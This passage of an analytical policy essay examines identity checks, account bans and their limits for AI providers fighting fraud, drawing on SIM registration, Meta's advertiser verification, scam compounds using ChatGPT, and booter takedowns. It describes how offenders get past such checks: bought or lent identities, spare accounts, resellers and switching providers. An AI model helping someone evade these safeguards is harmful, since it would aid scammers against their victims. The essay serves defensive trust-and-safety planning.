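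Operators have to carry out the registration, so they have a reason to play down its benefits. But *Missed connections*, a law-journal article, similarly concludes that governments justify registration on security grounds without offering evidence that it helps, and that some case studies suggest the opposite. The Institute for Security Studies' *More questions than answers* also found no evidence of a benefit in Tanzania, which collects biometric data from SIM users. Tanzanian law did not provide for immediate cancellation of a SIM card when its owner died, so criminals could keep using the dead person's details.

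Mexico introduced mandatory SIM registration in 2009 and repealed it three years later, after an assessment found that it had not helped to prevent, investigate or prosecute the relevant crimes (Statewatch, *UK history repeats itself with calls to introduce mandatory SIM registration*).

It would be unwise to credit the Philippines' registration law with the reported drop in complaints about text scams. Daily complaints fell from 121,826 in December 2022 to 193 less than two years later, after the law took effect, according to figures in the Daily Tribune's *Text scam incidence down, says DICT* (2024). A fall of more than 99% would be extraordinary, and another source gives figures that don't fit it. In Malaya's *Scam texts drop 3-fold*, an official of the telecoms regulator puts earlier reports at 150,000 to 200,000 messages a day, so the two series can't be counting the same thing. The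 official links a later fall to a ban on offshore gaming operators that began in 2025.

The regulator has admitted that text scams continued, and called registration "not a silver bullet", according to *SIM registration 'not silver bullet' vs text scams*. One reason is that the registered owner may not be the user. The Visayan Daily Star's *Better SIM registration?* quotes the regulator's complaint that people exploit online registration to sell their identities, and reports concern about sales of preregistered cards. The sellers presumably see little risk of prosecution. The selfie check has the same weakness, since an accurate record of a real person leads police to someone who only sold a card.

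Scammers also moved to other channels. The official quoted by Malaya noted a shift from ordinary texts to messaging apps. GSMA's *Rising Scam Exposure in the Philippines Underscores Need for Cross-Sector Action* reports that social media is now the leading channel for scams there, ahead of texts, messaging apps and calls. So even if registration reduced scam texts, that would not show that Filipinos lost less money to scams.

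This is consistent with the Cambridge prices, because an ID rule can make a country's numbers more expensive while fraud against its people continues. Offenders can buy foreign numbers, pay someone to register a card, or use a channel that doesn't need one. The evidence that registration reduces crime is poor, though it may sometimes do so. An AI provider should not count registration as a safeguard unless the provider's own data show that banned users find it harder to return from countries that require it.

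### Meta's advertisers in Taiwan

Taiwan is a better test because its government made platforms verify advertisers and Meta measured the results. A 2023 law required platforms to verify people who advertise financial products. The following year, regulators extended the requirement to all advertisers and told Meta it would be fined $180,000 for each unverified scam ad. Meta staff calculated that the fines would exceed the company's total profits in Taiwan. Meta complied, according to internal documents that Reuters described in December 2025.

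In Meta's own tests, verification immediately reduced scam ads by as much as 29% in Taiwan and Singapore, which has a similar rule. Taiwan's digital ministry reported that investment scam ads fell 96% over the past year and ads that impersonate someone fell 94%. But the ministry was also scanning ads with its own AI system, running a portal where citizens could report fraud, and working with companies to detect scams, so the 29% is a better guide to what verification achieves on its own. That figure is still an upper one for the immediate effect, and it comes from a company that estimated universal verification would cost it about $2 billion.

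Many of the scammers whose ads Meta blocked in Taiwan had chosen several countries at once, so Meta's system showed their ads more often in the others. One internal document said that revenue had been "redistributed/rerouted to the remaining target countries", and that the harm would be too. Meta recovered much of the lost revenue this way, which suggests that much of the harm moved as well. Staff concluded that unless the company enforced verification globally, it would mostly be relocating scams. In Horwitz's experiment, Taiwan and Singapore were likewise closed to his ads, but the United States, Britain, the EU, India and Brazil were open.

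Meta's spokesman disputed that the company had tried to stall regulation, and said verification works best alongside "other, higher-impact tools". The number of places with checks is growing. In 2025, Meta extended verification to securities ads in India and to campaigns in Thailand (PPC Land, *Meta removes 134 million scam ads in 2025 amid expanding fraud crisis*). In December 2026, the European Commission announced it had found "millions of these deceptive advertisements" on Facebook and Instagram (CNA, *EU says Meta failing to protect Facebook, Instagram users from scam ads*, 2026). Its preliminary findings call for better verification of advertisers (Abdullahi, *EU Says Meta Failed to Curb Scam Ads on Facebook and Instagram*, 2026).

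Displacement may be smaller for AI than it was for ads in Taiwan. Meta's advertising system moved the ads automatically, so scammers didn't have to do anything. A chatbot provider has no such system, so an offender who meets a document check must find another way in himself, and some will give up. Some displacement could still happen, especially if the offender only has to claim to live somewhere else.

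### When a check raises the offender's cost

An identity check raises an offender's costs only if there is no cheaper way to get the same thing. A document check in one country won't raise them if people in the next country can open the same account with an email address. Nor will a check on the consumer app if a reseller sells access without checking identity. Russia's ban on third parties registering accounts left this kind of gap. By September 2025, sellers of phone codes had suspended codes for Russian numbers, but sellers operating from Russia went on offering numbers from other countries, as the University of Cambridge noted.

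Other companies' services are also routes. If one provider demands his passport, the man in Phnom Penh will probably get his love letters from another chatbot or an open-weight model. That may help the provider, but it doesn't protect the widow. Checks make more difference when few companies offer a capability and all of them guard it, so a strict check makes more sense for Daybreak Red than for ordinary ChatGPT. The advantage lasts only until somebody offers the same capability without a check.

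The cost to an offender also depends on how long each false identity lasts. Suppose an identity that passes a document check costs $200. If the provider detects the misuse and bans the account after a week, and the offender has to buy a new identity each time, he pays about $870 a month. If the account lasts a year, he pays about $17 a month. A provider whose identity check can be beaten cheaply may therefore do better to improve detection than to demand another document. It must also stop banned documents from being reused, or the offender pays the $200 only once.

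Where enforcement is weak, the hardest problem for identity checks is people who lend their face or name to someone else. Lending an identity to a fraudster is risky in a country with working police, and lenders will want to be paid for that risk. Where nobody investigates, the price falls towards the value of a few minutes in front of a camera. Asking for a sharper selfie doesn't restore the risk, but a provider can ask for new selfies at unpredictable times, so that the lender has to stay available, and look for signs that an account has changed hands. Both measures raise the price of a lent identity without help from the police, but they also interrupt honest users more often.

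## Whom identity checks shut out, and what can replace documents

Document checks also turn away people who mean no harm. Tighter checks may shut out more honest users in places where false identities are cheap than elsewhere, because poor record-keeping makes documents easier to forge and also leaves some citizens without any.

More than 800 million people, about one in ten worldwide, have no official proof of identity, according to the World Bank's *Global progress in identification*, which uses 2024 data. Over half are children whose births were never registered. Few of those children could hold an AI account anyway (Anthropic may ban users under 18), so the relevant group here is the roughly 400 million adults.

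Sub-Saharan Africa accounts for 412 million of the total, according to Women's World Banking's *Why women lack ID* (2026). A full regional breakdown for 2021 comes from Clark, Metz and Casher (2022), in *ID4D Global Dataset 2021*:

| Region | People without ID, 2021 (millions) | Of whom adults (millions) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 471.9 | 240.0 |
| South Asia | 202.1 | 72.5 |
| East Asia and Pacific | 75.4 | 30.4 |
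| Middle East and North Africa | 38.8 | 27.9 |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 32.9 | 24.7 |
| Europe and Central Asia | 21.4 | 20.6 |
| North America | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| World | 843 | 417 |

These figures are estimates that combine surveys, registration totals, voter rolls and birth records. Clark and colleagues got world totals between 790 and 947 million when they used other reasonable choices of data, so the fall since 2021 is small compared with the uncertainty.

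Figures by sex cover only countries with survey data. In low-income countries, 35% of women and 27% of men lacked ID in 2021. The gap is wider in Niger, where 43% of women and 63% of men had ID in 2024, and in Guinea, where 42% of women and 52% of men had it, according to the World Bank's *The Global Findex Database 2025* (2025). Across all low- and middle-income countries, though, 95% of adults have ID, and the World Bank lists only eight countries where fewer than 70% do, all in sub-Saharan Africa. Age matters more than sex. In countries with low coverage, people aged 15 to 24 were about 20 percentage points less likely to have ID than older people with the same education, income and location.

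These figures don't directly measure the share of AI users that a document check would exclude. People without ID are more often poor and rural, and many have trouble getting online. In Uganda, 79% of adults without ID reported difficulty buying a SIM card. Some would already have failed a phone check, and others would never have tried to sign up.

### Genuine documents that fail a remote check

Many more people have an ID that a foreign company can't confirm. The 2021 edition of the World Bank's *ID4D Global Dataset* counts at least 1.25 billion people without a digitally verifiable identity. That figure must include many people with no ID, since only about 635 million live in countries known to lack any digital means of verifying identity, even in person. Some 375 million live where identity records are mostly on paper.

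Whether someone passes an identity check can depend as much on the provider's rules as on the state of their country's register. Anthropic's check for Claude requires a physical, legible, undamaged government ID with a photo, and different parts of that rule exclude different people. Someone from a country with an excellent register fails if her ID is only on her phone, while someone with a plastic card from a country with paper records may pass.

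Refusing digital IDs probably does little harm today, because most people with an ID on their phone presumably have a card too. That may change as digital IDs spread. *Making Digital Credentials Work for Everyone* (Eichholtzer, 2026) counts 89 countries with online digital ID, up from 81 in 2021. Accepting only digital IDs would be worse, since in Türkiye women are 11 percentage points less likely than men to own one.

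Refusing temporary paper IDs affects people waiting for a card and displaced people whose only document is a provisional certificate. It's less clear what happens to people from the 14 or more countries where the ordinary national ID is paper. The photo requirement excludes anyone who relies on a birth certificate or a voter card without a photo.

The ban on damaged documents is hardest on people who can't easily replace a worn card. The World Bank knows of only 15 countries that replace IDs for free in all circumstances. Anthropic allows several attempts and has a form for people who still can't verify. It says retaking the photo in better light or using a different government ID solves most failures, but people with only one ID can't use the second remedy.

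OpenAI's individual route to Daybreak, its trusted access for security work, requires a paid plan, so it also excludes people who cannot pay online. Worldwide, 1.3 billion adults have no financial account of any kind. In sub-Saharan Africa, 20% of adults have only a mobile money account, which helps only if the seller accepts mobile money.

The hardware key is a separate obstacle, because a passkey saved on a phone doesn't count. Yubico (2026), which makes such keys, extended its specially priced OpenAI bundle to ten more countries in September, none of them in sub-Saharan Africa. A researcher in Lagos can use another certified key, but she has to find one and have it delivered. If she then fails the identity check, OpenAI's support staff can't override the decision or give details of the checks behind it.

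Neither company's published rules include the share of honest users who fail identity checks. A provider can measure part of this by recording how many people in each country are asked for a document, submit one, pass, and win an appeal. People who leave after being asked are the hardest to interpret, because they include both abusers and people with no document to submit.

### How many honest users for each abuser?

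Suppose 100,000 honest people and 100 abusers want to use an AI service in each of two invented countries. In country A, 99% of the honest people have an acceptable document, and in country B 60% do. In both, the identity check wrongly rejects 3% of the honest people who show an acceptable document and stops 60 of the 100 abusers.

| | Country A | Country B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Honest people without an acceptable document | 1,000 | 40,000 |
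| Honest people wrongly rejected | 2,970 | 1,800 |
| Total honest users lost | 3,970 | 41,800 |
| Abusers stopped | 60 | 60 |
| Honest users lost per abuser stopped | 66 | 697 |

An identity check shuts out H × (1 − c + c × r) ÷ (M × s) honest people for each abuser it stops, where H is the number of honest people, M is the number of abusers, c is the share of honest people with an acceptable document, r is the false-rejection rate, and s is the share of abusers stopped.

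The company that runs the check would report a false-rejection rate of 3% in both countries and would count fewer wrongly rejected people in country B. Its statistics would leave out the 40,000 people who had no document to show. Better cameras and appeals don't help these people, so halving the false-rejection rate cuts the loss per abuser from 66 to 41 in country A, but only from 697 to 682 in country B.

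Whether 697 is too many depends on how much harm the abuser would have done. Suppose each stopped abuser would have stolen $40,000, like the man in Phnom Penh, and each honest user loses a service worth $100 a year. In the first year, the check costs honest users $6,600 per abuser in country A and $69,700 in country B, so it is worth having only in A. The check is worth less in both countries if some abusers move to another chatbot. For a capability that could help someone kill thousands of people, the check would be worth having even in country B, if it actually stopped the abuser.

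A provider can improve these numbers by checking fewer people. If its monitoring in country B flags 1,000 honest users and 80 abusers, and it checks only them, it loses 418 honest users and stops 48 abusers, or about nine honest users lost for each abuser stopped. Compared with checking everyone, it stops 12 fewer abusers but keeps more than 41,000 honest users it would otherwise lose.

### What banks do about customers without papers

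Banks have had this problem for longer, because rules against money laundering require them to identify their customers. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets the international standards, recommends a risk-based approach, in which banks check low-risk customers and products less and high-risk ones more. In 2025, FATF strengthened the expectation in its first recommendation that controls be proportionate, and then issued new guidance on financial inclusion.

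FATF's president, Elisa de Anda Madrazo, argues that most people excluded from the financial system lack money or formal documents and are not higher risk. She adds that bringing them in shrinks the informal markets where criminals hide. AI abusers could hide in a similar way if honest people who fail an identity check buy access from resellers, because the provider would then find it harder to tell the two groups apart.

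A common way to apply the approach is a tiered account. A customer with little proof of identity starts with low limits on balances and transfers, which rise as the customer provides more proof. Banks in Singapore also offer limited accounts to people who are themselves a higher risk, such as former offenders in serious financial crimes. These accounts cover basic needs, and the banks monitor them more closely. The banks must document their risk assessments and provide a clear review process when they reject a customer or close an account.

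As a substitute for an identity document, Sweden's Migration Agency confirms an asylum seeker's identity to the bank online. The bank then relies on the records of the country where the customer now lives, which may be far better than those of the country she left.

FATF's announcement of the guidance gives no results for either country. There are some results for Ethiopia, which instead made a better ID easier to use. Banks, phone companies and notaries there built the national digital ID, Fayda, into their procedures. Transaction times fell by 46% to 56% and the cost of acquiring a customer by 4% to 48%, according to Women's World Banking's *How policymakers can close the digital ID gender gap* (2026). Cheaper checks make it easier to serve poor customers, but these figures don't show whether fraud rose or fell.

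Tiers would need some changes to work for AI. A transfer limit works in a bank because the harm from money laundering grows with the amount laundered. A message limit would restrain a spammer in the same way, but the man in Phnom Penh needs only a modest number of love letters, and someone who wants help with a weapon may need only one good answer. An AI provider should base its tiers mainly on which tasks the model will help with. Anyone could use it for writing and study, while help with attacking computer systems would require more proof. Providers could easily copy Singapore's review process, which would help OpenAI's applicants.

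### Asking someone who knows the applicant

A security analyst in Conakry, Guinea, might still be waiting for an identity card that was due two years ago. Her university, her employer or the national computer emergency team, which coordinates the country's response to cyberattacks, could tell an AI provider who she is and why she needs a particular capability. They may also know more about her work than a passport would show.

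OpenAI's separate route for organisations comes closest to this. An employee without a passport could still get access if OpenAI verifies only the organisation, but an independent researcher has no organisation to apply for her.

Those who vouch for someone often gain from saying yes and lose little if that person turns out to be an abuser. The vendors that supplied Anthropic's contractors, for example, had reason to fill places. A provider can give institutions that vouch for users something to lose. It could start each institution with ten places, require a named official to answer for the people it recommends, and cut the allocation when it bans one of them. The small allocation also limits the damage if the official takes bribes.

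A government that controls the universities and the emergency team can refuse to vouch for a critic and can recommend its own hackers, and no quota solves this problem. In such a country, a provider should accept vouching from outside, such as from a foreign university that has worked with the applicant, and give an official recommendation little weight by itself.

### Earning access over time

The analyst could instead start with an ordinary account and gain more access as she builds a record of legitimate use. This is the most open of the substitutes because it needs no document or institution. It also lets the provider judge conduct, which is what the provider cares about.

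But a waiting period does little to stop a patient attacker. If an account gains extra capabilities after 13 weeks without a violation, someone who opens a new account every week waits 13 weeks for the first to qualify, then gets another every week. He can also buy qualifying accounts from other people. The account's record therefore has to include something hard to produce in bulk, such as months of coherent work on a real project, and the provider should review the account again if its behaviour changes suddenly.

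Honest users' histories may also make them look suspicious. A security analyst asks about break-ins as part of her job, and to an automated system her history may look much like an intruder's. *Becoming Suspicious Across Borders* (Pavlidis, Chatzichristofis and Gavriil, 2026) describes this problem in finance. Older monitoring systems flagged transactions that matched known warning signs, so a customer could in principle dispute a particular decision. Newer ones continuously update a risk score from patterns across many transactions and sometimes several countries. The customer then has no single act to explain, and confidentiality rules limit what the bank may tell her.

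This is a legal argument, and Pavlidis and colleagues don't measure how many innocent customers suffer. Still, AI providers could easily repeat the mistake. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the milestones for each level of access, keep the detection signals secret, and let a person who falls short ask staff to review her work.

### Using the model inside an institution

A provider could also give the account to an institution and let the analyst use the model only on the institution's premises or network, where staff know her and someone reads the logs. This is a stronger safeguard than a letter of recommendation because the institution can see what she does and stop her the same day. OpenAI's list of approved internet addresses for GPT-6 Cyber is a partial version of this approach.

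Such access suits rare, dangerous capabilities better than everyday use, because a person must live near a suitable institution and be welcome there. Distance already keeps many people from getting documents. In countries where women are much less likely than men to have ID, 47% of surveyed women without it said the registration centre was too far away. A university terminal in the capital would exclude many of the same people.

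The institution must also be trustworthy. If it rents out its login, the provider sees an approved address and has no reason to suspect anything. If its managers report to a security ministry, the analyst's questions may reach the ministry too. A provider could inspect the arrangements, but doing this properly would require people on site, which is realistic for twenty institutions but hardly for twenty thousand.

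### When the identity record is itself a danger

An identity record links a name and a face to an account and everything its owner has asked. That link is what makes the check useful against a fraudster in a country with working police, but it can also give a journalist under a repressive government a reason not to use the service. Persona holds the documents and selfies, but Anthropic decides how long to keep them and can view them when it needs to, for example to review an appeal. A legal demand could therefore still reach the images even though they aren't stored on Anthropic's own systems.

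Anthropic promises to share identity data only under valid legal process. This is sensible where courts are independent, but where judges approve whatever the security service requests, a formally valid demand may still be a form of persecution. Anthropic's help page doesn't specify whose legal process counts, and a provider should settle this before it starts asking users for identity documents.

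Some people already avoid official identification for related reasons. Clark and colleagues found that about 18% of adults without ID cited discomfort with sharing personal information as one reason. They note that this could reflect mistrust of the institutions or bad treatment by registration officials. A document check would tend to exclude people with such fears even where ID cards are free and the registration office is nearby.

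One way to collect less is a verifiable credential, a digitally signed statement that reveals only what a transaction requires. The analyst could prove that she is an adult and works in security without giving her name or address. Eichholtzer points out that such credentials can work offline and that a QR code on paper can help people without a good smartphone. The credentials still depend on an honest issuer, and somebody has to decide who is liable when a provider accepts a false one. A provider that knows less about its users also has less information to give the police when it catches a criminal.

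Providers can also delete the images after the check and keep only the result. To stop a banned person from reusing a document, they can store a fingerprint of its number. This is a code computed from the number that cannot be directly reversed. But most national ID numbers have only about 10 to 13 digits, and few countries are known to generate them completely at random, so a thief with a list of unprotected fingerprints could compute the code for every possible number and look for matches.

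Adding a secret key to the calculation, and storing the key separately, protects against a thief who has only the list. It doesn't protect against a government that already knows a critic's ID number and can compel the provider to check whether that number is on the list. Preventing that would require deleting the fingerprint as well, but then the provider could no longer recognise a banned document.

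Keeping identity records does the least good in countries where police never use them, and it is most dangerous where police abuse them. Providers should therefore keep less identity data on users in these countries than on users in countries with reliable courts, even though security staff may trust the former less and want more data on them. A provider that can't protect identity records should offer its ordinary service without asking for a document and withhold only the capabilities that would be dangerous to give someone it can't identify.

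## What an account ban achieves when no arrest follows

A provider that can't identify its users can still close their accounts. If no arrest follows, the offender can try again the same day, so the effect of a ban depends on how soon the provider notices the misuse, how quickly the offender gets another account, and whether he ever gives up.

### From a flag to an appeal

A ban usually begins when a classifier flags an account. Anthropic's classifiers are versions of Claude, each built to detect one type of harm, according to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026). The company also takes reports from users.

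Anthropic closed about 63,000 accounts a day in the first half of 2026. Staff can't review every flagged account at that scale, so software presumably made most of the decisions.

The provider next looks for other accounts run by the same people. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes evidence that can link such accounts. The company accused three Chinese AI labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own models on Claude's answers. In one lab's campaign, accounts shared payment methods, sent identical patterns of requests and were active at coordinated times. Anthropic also compared network addresses and technical details of the requests.

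None of these signals requires an identity document, so a provider can link accounts even in a country with no population register. But it will wrongly link some accounts, because a mobile operator may put many customers behind one network address, and people who share a phone or an internet café can look like one person with many accounts. A provider should have a second signal, such as a shared payment card, before it bans someone for a shared address.

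To stop banned users from registering again, the provider compares each new account with the data it kept from banned ones. OpenAI's vice president of global policy told a Canadian minister that the company's system for this had missed a banned user's second account (O'Leary, 2026). OpenAI found that account only after the user's name became public, and until then it had no reason to think the ban had failed.

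A banned user can appeal, which is the only point in the process where the provider hears the other side.

### Why 11.4 million bans don't measure prevented harm

Anthropic (2025) reported 1.1 million bans for the second half of 2024. Its count fell in the first half of 2025, then more than doubled in the second half (Anthropic, 2026). In the first half of 2026, it rose nearly eightfold.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals that succeeded |
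| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Appeals have become about three times as likely to succeed. Anthropic may be banning more innocent people, or its reviewers may have become more willing to admit mistakes. The true number of wrongful bans is probably well above 42,000, because only 3.5% of bans led to an appeal and some innocent people will have left instead of appealing.

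The total of 11.4 million banned accounts is a poor measure of harm. Anthropic doesn't break it down by reason, and its grounds for a ban include using Claude from a country where the company doesn't offer it, so some of those accounts may have hurt nobody. The total also counts accounts, not offenders, and one reseller that Anthropic caught was running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time. When a ban fails to keep an offender out and Anthropic bans him again, the total goes up.

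Police rarely ask Anthropic for data on its users. Between July and December 2025, the company banned 1.45 million accounts, and by its count governments demanded data on at most 63. Eight of these were in requests for content, such as a user's prompts, and 55 were in requests for other records. That is fewer than one account for every 20,000 banned. The 63 may include accounts that were never banned, and they exclude any that Anthropic reported on its own initiative. A planner should assume that almost no ban will lead to police action.

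### A model of bans and returns

Suppose an account lasts T days before the provider bans it, and the offender takes D days to replace it. He is then active for T ÷ (T + D) of the time. The table uses invented numbers, with T = 3, and assumes the offender replaces every banned account.

| | Replacement takes 1 day | Replacement takes 30 days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of time active | 75% | 9% |
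| Days active in a year | 274 | 33 |
| Bans in a year | 91 | 11 |

A provider that lets a banned user back after one day bans eight times as many of his accounts as a provider that keeps him out for thirty days, but he also works eight times as long over the same period. The first provider's transparency report would look more impressive because it would show more bans.

Now suppose that each ban makes him stop for good with probability q. On average he uses 1/q accounts before he stops, which is five if q is 0.2 and 500 if q is 0.002 (also invented). At three days per account, that is 15 or 1,500 days of misuse. A delay before each new account spreads the misuse over a longer period without changing these totals. Getting through 500 accounts would take him about five and a half years with a one-day wait and 45 years with a 30-day wait, by which time he would presumably have stopped for some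 other reason.

An arrest would stop a banned fraudster, and fear of punishment might. Without either, he keeps coming back until the work no longer pays or he finds another chatbot or an open-weight model that will do. When he stops, the provider can't tell whether he gave up fraud or took it elsewhere.

The model rests on four assumptions, each of which can fail: he has one account at a time, T, D and q stay the same from ban to ban, he can do nothing without an account, and harm grows with the time he is active.

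An offender with spare accounts may lose no time when one is banned. If he keeps k accounts and the provider bans each independently, at least one is working for 1 − (D ÷ (T + D))^k of the time. With ten accounts and a 30-day replacement time, that is 61%, compared with 9% for a single account. If the provider links the ten accounts and closes them on the same day, the figure falls to 9%. For an offender like this, finding linked accounts helps more than catching each one a little sooner. Anthropic found that a new account replaced each one it banned at the reseller with 20,000 accounts.

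People also differ in how easily they give up. Suppose that of 100 offenders, 80 have a q of 0.5 and 20 have a q of 0.002. The 80 use 160 accounts in total before they stop, and the 20 use 10,000. Most of the offenders quit after one or two bans, but 98% of the bans fall on the 20 who rarely quit. A provider that follows up only first-time offenders would conclude that its bans work well.

Harm doesn't always grow with the time a user is active. The man in Phnom Penh spent two months on the widow in Auckland. A day without a chatbot would hardly have interrupted him, but he might have lost her after a month without one, unless he could manage the English himself. If someone wanted a single dangerous answer and got it before the ban, how long he takes to return makes no difference.

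The provider controls T more directly than D or q, but may not always want T to be short. Customers who broke Anthropic's rules brought in an estimated 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026), which draws on the company's filing to go public. A reviewer could check whether large paying accounts stay open longer after a first flag than free accounts do.

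### The scam network around Poipet

OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 2026) describes a case that resembles the invented fraud, but on the scale of an organisation. According to OpenAI, the coordinated network of ChatGPT accounts was very likely in Cambodia and probably in or around Poipet, a city that press reports have repeatedly linked to scam compounds. OpenAI began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp. A messaging company may notice one account writing to hundreds of strangers, which a chatbot provider can't see.

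The network ran several frauds at once. Its members used ChatGPT to write and translate messages from invented lovers and investment experts, to offer fake gambling bonuses, and to pose as police officers demanding fines. They made images of forged passports, legal notices and share-purchase confirmations. They also used it for office work, such as internal announcements and messages between staff who didn't share a language.

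Some of that office work suggested forced labour. Users made advertisements for "chatter" jobs in Poipet that promised flights, meals, accommodation and work permits. They kept records of workers' debts, fines and salary deductions. In some conversations, users mentioned apparent detention and escape attempts, or asked about the criminal liability of people forced by traffickers to run scams. OpenAI could not determine any particular person's circumstances.

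OpenAI banned the accounts, passed indicators to industry partners and "relevant authorities", and took steps to make it harder for the network to return. OpenAI doesn't name the authorities or report what they did. It also doesn't say how many accounts there were, how long they had been active, or whether anyone came back, so an outsider can't estimate T, D or q for this case. The total losses are unknown. The scammers' own messages suggest they may have dealt with hundreds of targets, and some mention victims who lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI couldn't verify this.

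A ban affects a scam compound differently from a scammer working alone. If OpenAI closes a captive worker's account, the worker cannot decide to give up fraud, so whether the fraud stops depends on the managers. They lose some hours of that worker's time, but they could order real people in the compound to pass an identity check.

ABC News' *How global scammers use US tech to fleece people* (2026) describes the work of Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, an Indian man whom traffickers took to a scam centre in Myanmar. On a typical shift, he said, he chatted with more than 100 people while supervisors carrying electric batons walked between the desks. Records he smuggled out show about 50,000 targets in one month. He used specialised software built on American AI models.

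AP (2026), which investigated with the television programme Frontline, identified two such software suites at compounds in Southeast Asia. They used ChatGPT most, but also Google's Gemini and other models. OpenAI banned three accounts based on AP's information. Three is few compared with 11.4 million, but closing a software seller's account interrupts every compound that bought the product. The interruption may be short, because software that already works with several models can switch to another.

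### Did the same people come back?

OpenAI had reported on other Cambodian networks before Poipet. *Romance-baiting scam* (2025) and *Task scam* (2025) each covered one in February 2025. *Operation “Wrong Number”* (2025) followed in June, and *Scam operations* (2025) added at least two more networks in October. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) described another two in February 2026, which OpenAI named Date Bait and False Witness.

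| Report | What the scammers offered | Whom they approached |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February 2025 | Romance, then investments | Mostly men over 40, often in medical professions |
| February 2025 | Paid work writing reviews | Job seekers, in Urdu and English |
| June 2025 | Paid work liking social media posts | People in at least six languages, including Swahili and Haitian Creole |
| October 2025 | Investment with fake trading firms | People in several countries, including by text message to US numbers |
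| February 2026 (Date Bait) | A fake dating agency | Young men in Indonesia |
| February 2026 (False Witness) | Fake lawyers who would recover stolen money | People who had already lost money to fraud |
| July 2026 (Poipet) | Investment, romance, gambling, escape from fake fines | Hundreds of possible targets, countries not given |

OpenAI doesn't claim that the same gang keeps coming back. The schemes and languages differ, which suggests different groups. But the Poipet network ran four kinds of fraud at once, so a change of scheme doesn't rule out the same managers. People may also move between compounds and take their methods with them.

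OpenAI does report it when it finds that a banned operation has returned. Its 2025 report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* refers to "recidivism" by an influence operation that probably came from Russia. In October 2025, OpenAI wrote that scam centres very often respond to a disruption by trying to restart with some changes in behaviour, but it didn't say what share succeeded or how long they took.

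The table may also reflect where companies were looking. A tip from Meta led to the Urdu case, and one from WhatsApp, which Meta owns, led to the Poipet case. A country will appear more often in OpenAI's reports if a partner is already looking for scam compounds there.

The series shows that 17 months of bans did not end the use of ChatGPT by scam operations in Cambodia. It makes no difference to the widow in Auckland whether an old gang returned or a new one replaced it, but the provider needs to know, because returning gangs call for better linking of accounts and new gangs call for faster detection.

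### How long takedowns last

AI providers haven't published data on how quickly banned users return, so the best measurements come from another online crime. Booters are websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, with subscriptions starting at a few dollars a month. These attacks flood a victim's internet connection with traffic until it stops working. In *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) studied what happened after American, British and Dutch police and their partners seized the largest booters' web addresses in two waves.

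| | December 2022 | May 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Booters seized | 48 | 11 |
| Booters that returned | 25 | 11 |
| Median time to return | 19 hours | 42 hours |
| Effect on attacks worldwide | Down 20–40%, for about six weeks at most | Little or none |

Some of the researchers had helped police choose the targets, and they hosted the warning page that replaced the seized sites, so they could count the visitors. They measured attacks using four separate datasets, including attackers' traffic recorded by decoy servers and the booters' own advertised attack counts.

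All four datasets showed a significant fall in attacks after the first wave of seizures, but in the one dataset that could distinguish types of attack, only one type fell significantly. Attacks often fall around Christmas anyway, so Vu and colleagues treat the measured drop as an upper bound on the seizures' effect.

Nine of the 11 booters seized in May had already come back once, after the December seizure. For booters that returned, the typical time between registering a new web address and getting the site online fell from eight hours after the December seizure to two hours after the May one.

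This pattern doesn't fit a constant q. Nearly half of the booters disappeared after the first wave, but none did after the second, when police were mostly targeting operators who had already come back once. The numbers are small, but an AI provider's second ban on a person may well be much less likely to stop them than its first.

Booters that returned at new addresses got 80–90% fewer visits than before, but attacks recovered within weeks, partly because new small booters opened. The two largest booters had survived both waves. If the police had measured only the traffic to returned sites, they would have thought the operation was a lasting success.

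Operators can also prepare for a takedown. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) found that one of the 15 booters the FBI seized in December 2018 was back among the million most popular websites within three days, at a new address. Someone had registered that address in June and left it unused. Customers could log in with their old passwords.

A banned scammer can switch AI accounts without losing his victim, who still hears from him on WhatsApp and never knew which chatbot he used. A booter (a DDoS-for-hire service) is more vulnerable in this respect, because its customers have to find its new address. A provider therefore shouldn't expect a ban to cut a scammer's business by 80–90%. Resellers of AI access are more like booters, because their customers notice when the service stops and may not follow it to a new name.

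The December 2022 operation also included seven arrests, six in the United States and one in Britain. An AI provider acting alone can't arrest anyone, so a large round of bans would probably reduce misuse for less than six weeks.

Scam compounds have recovered from stronger measures as well. At least 25 new compounds went up deeper inside Myanmar after a crackdown on the Thai border in autumn 2025, according to satellite images that ABC News reported in June 2026. Starlink, the satellite internet company, said it had cut off 2,500 terminals near compounds during the crackdown, but by the following spring people at at least 13 of the new sites were using Starlink.

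### The case for banning anyway

Twenty-three of the 48 booters seized in December 2022 never came back, and two of their operators openly tried to sell their software or find other work. A ban can also make a casual offender give up. Casual offenders may account for few of the bans in a provider's statistics, but they can be most of the people banned, and removing them takes the provider little effort.

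Delaying an offender has some value even when he is certain to return. Without an account, he writes fewer or worse messages, and a target may talk to her daughter or her bank before he returns. Six weeks with fewer attacks also spared some victims, although the attacks then resumed.

A ban can do more than make the offender buy a new account. The Date Bait network had connected OpenAI's models to a chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist and passed men on to human scammers. If a ban cuts that connection, someone has to rebuild it. When WhatsApp banned the fake investment groups of a Cambodian network, the scammers had to tell their targets that a competitor had falsely reported them. Some targets presumably believed this, but all of them now had a reason to ask questions.

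Investigators also learn things before they close an account, and that knowledge can long outlast the ban. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that in every case it describes, the company used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards. In the Poipet case, OpenAI could look for the same forged documents and invented personas in other accounts, and give other companies warning signals that don't depend on the police.

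A provider that closes an account can no longer watch it to find others linked to it. Another week of observation may reveal forty linked accounts, but a victim may lose her savings in that week. Police who are building a case may have a good reason to ask for the delay. If no arrest will follow, the only reason to wait is to find the rest of the network, so the provider should set a deadline in hours or days and then close all the accounts it has found at the same time.

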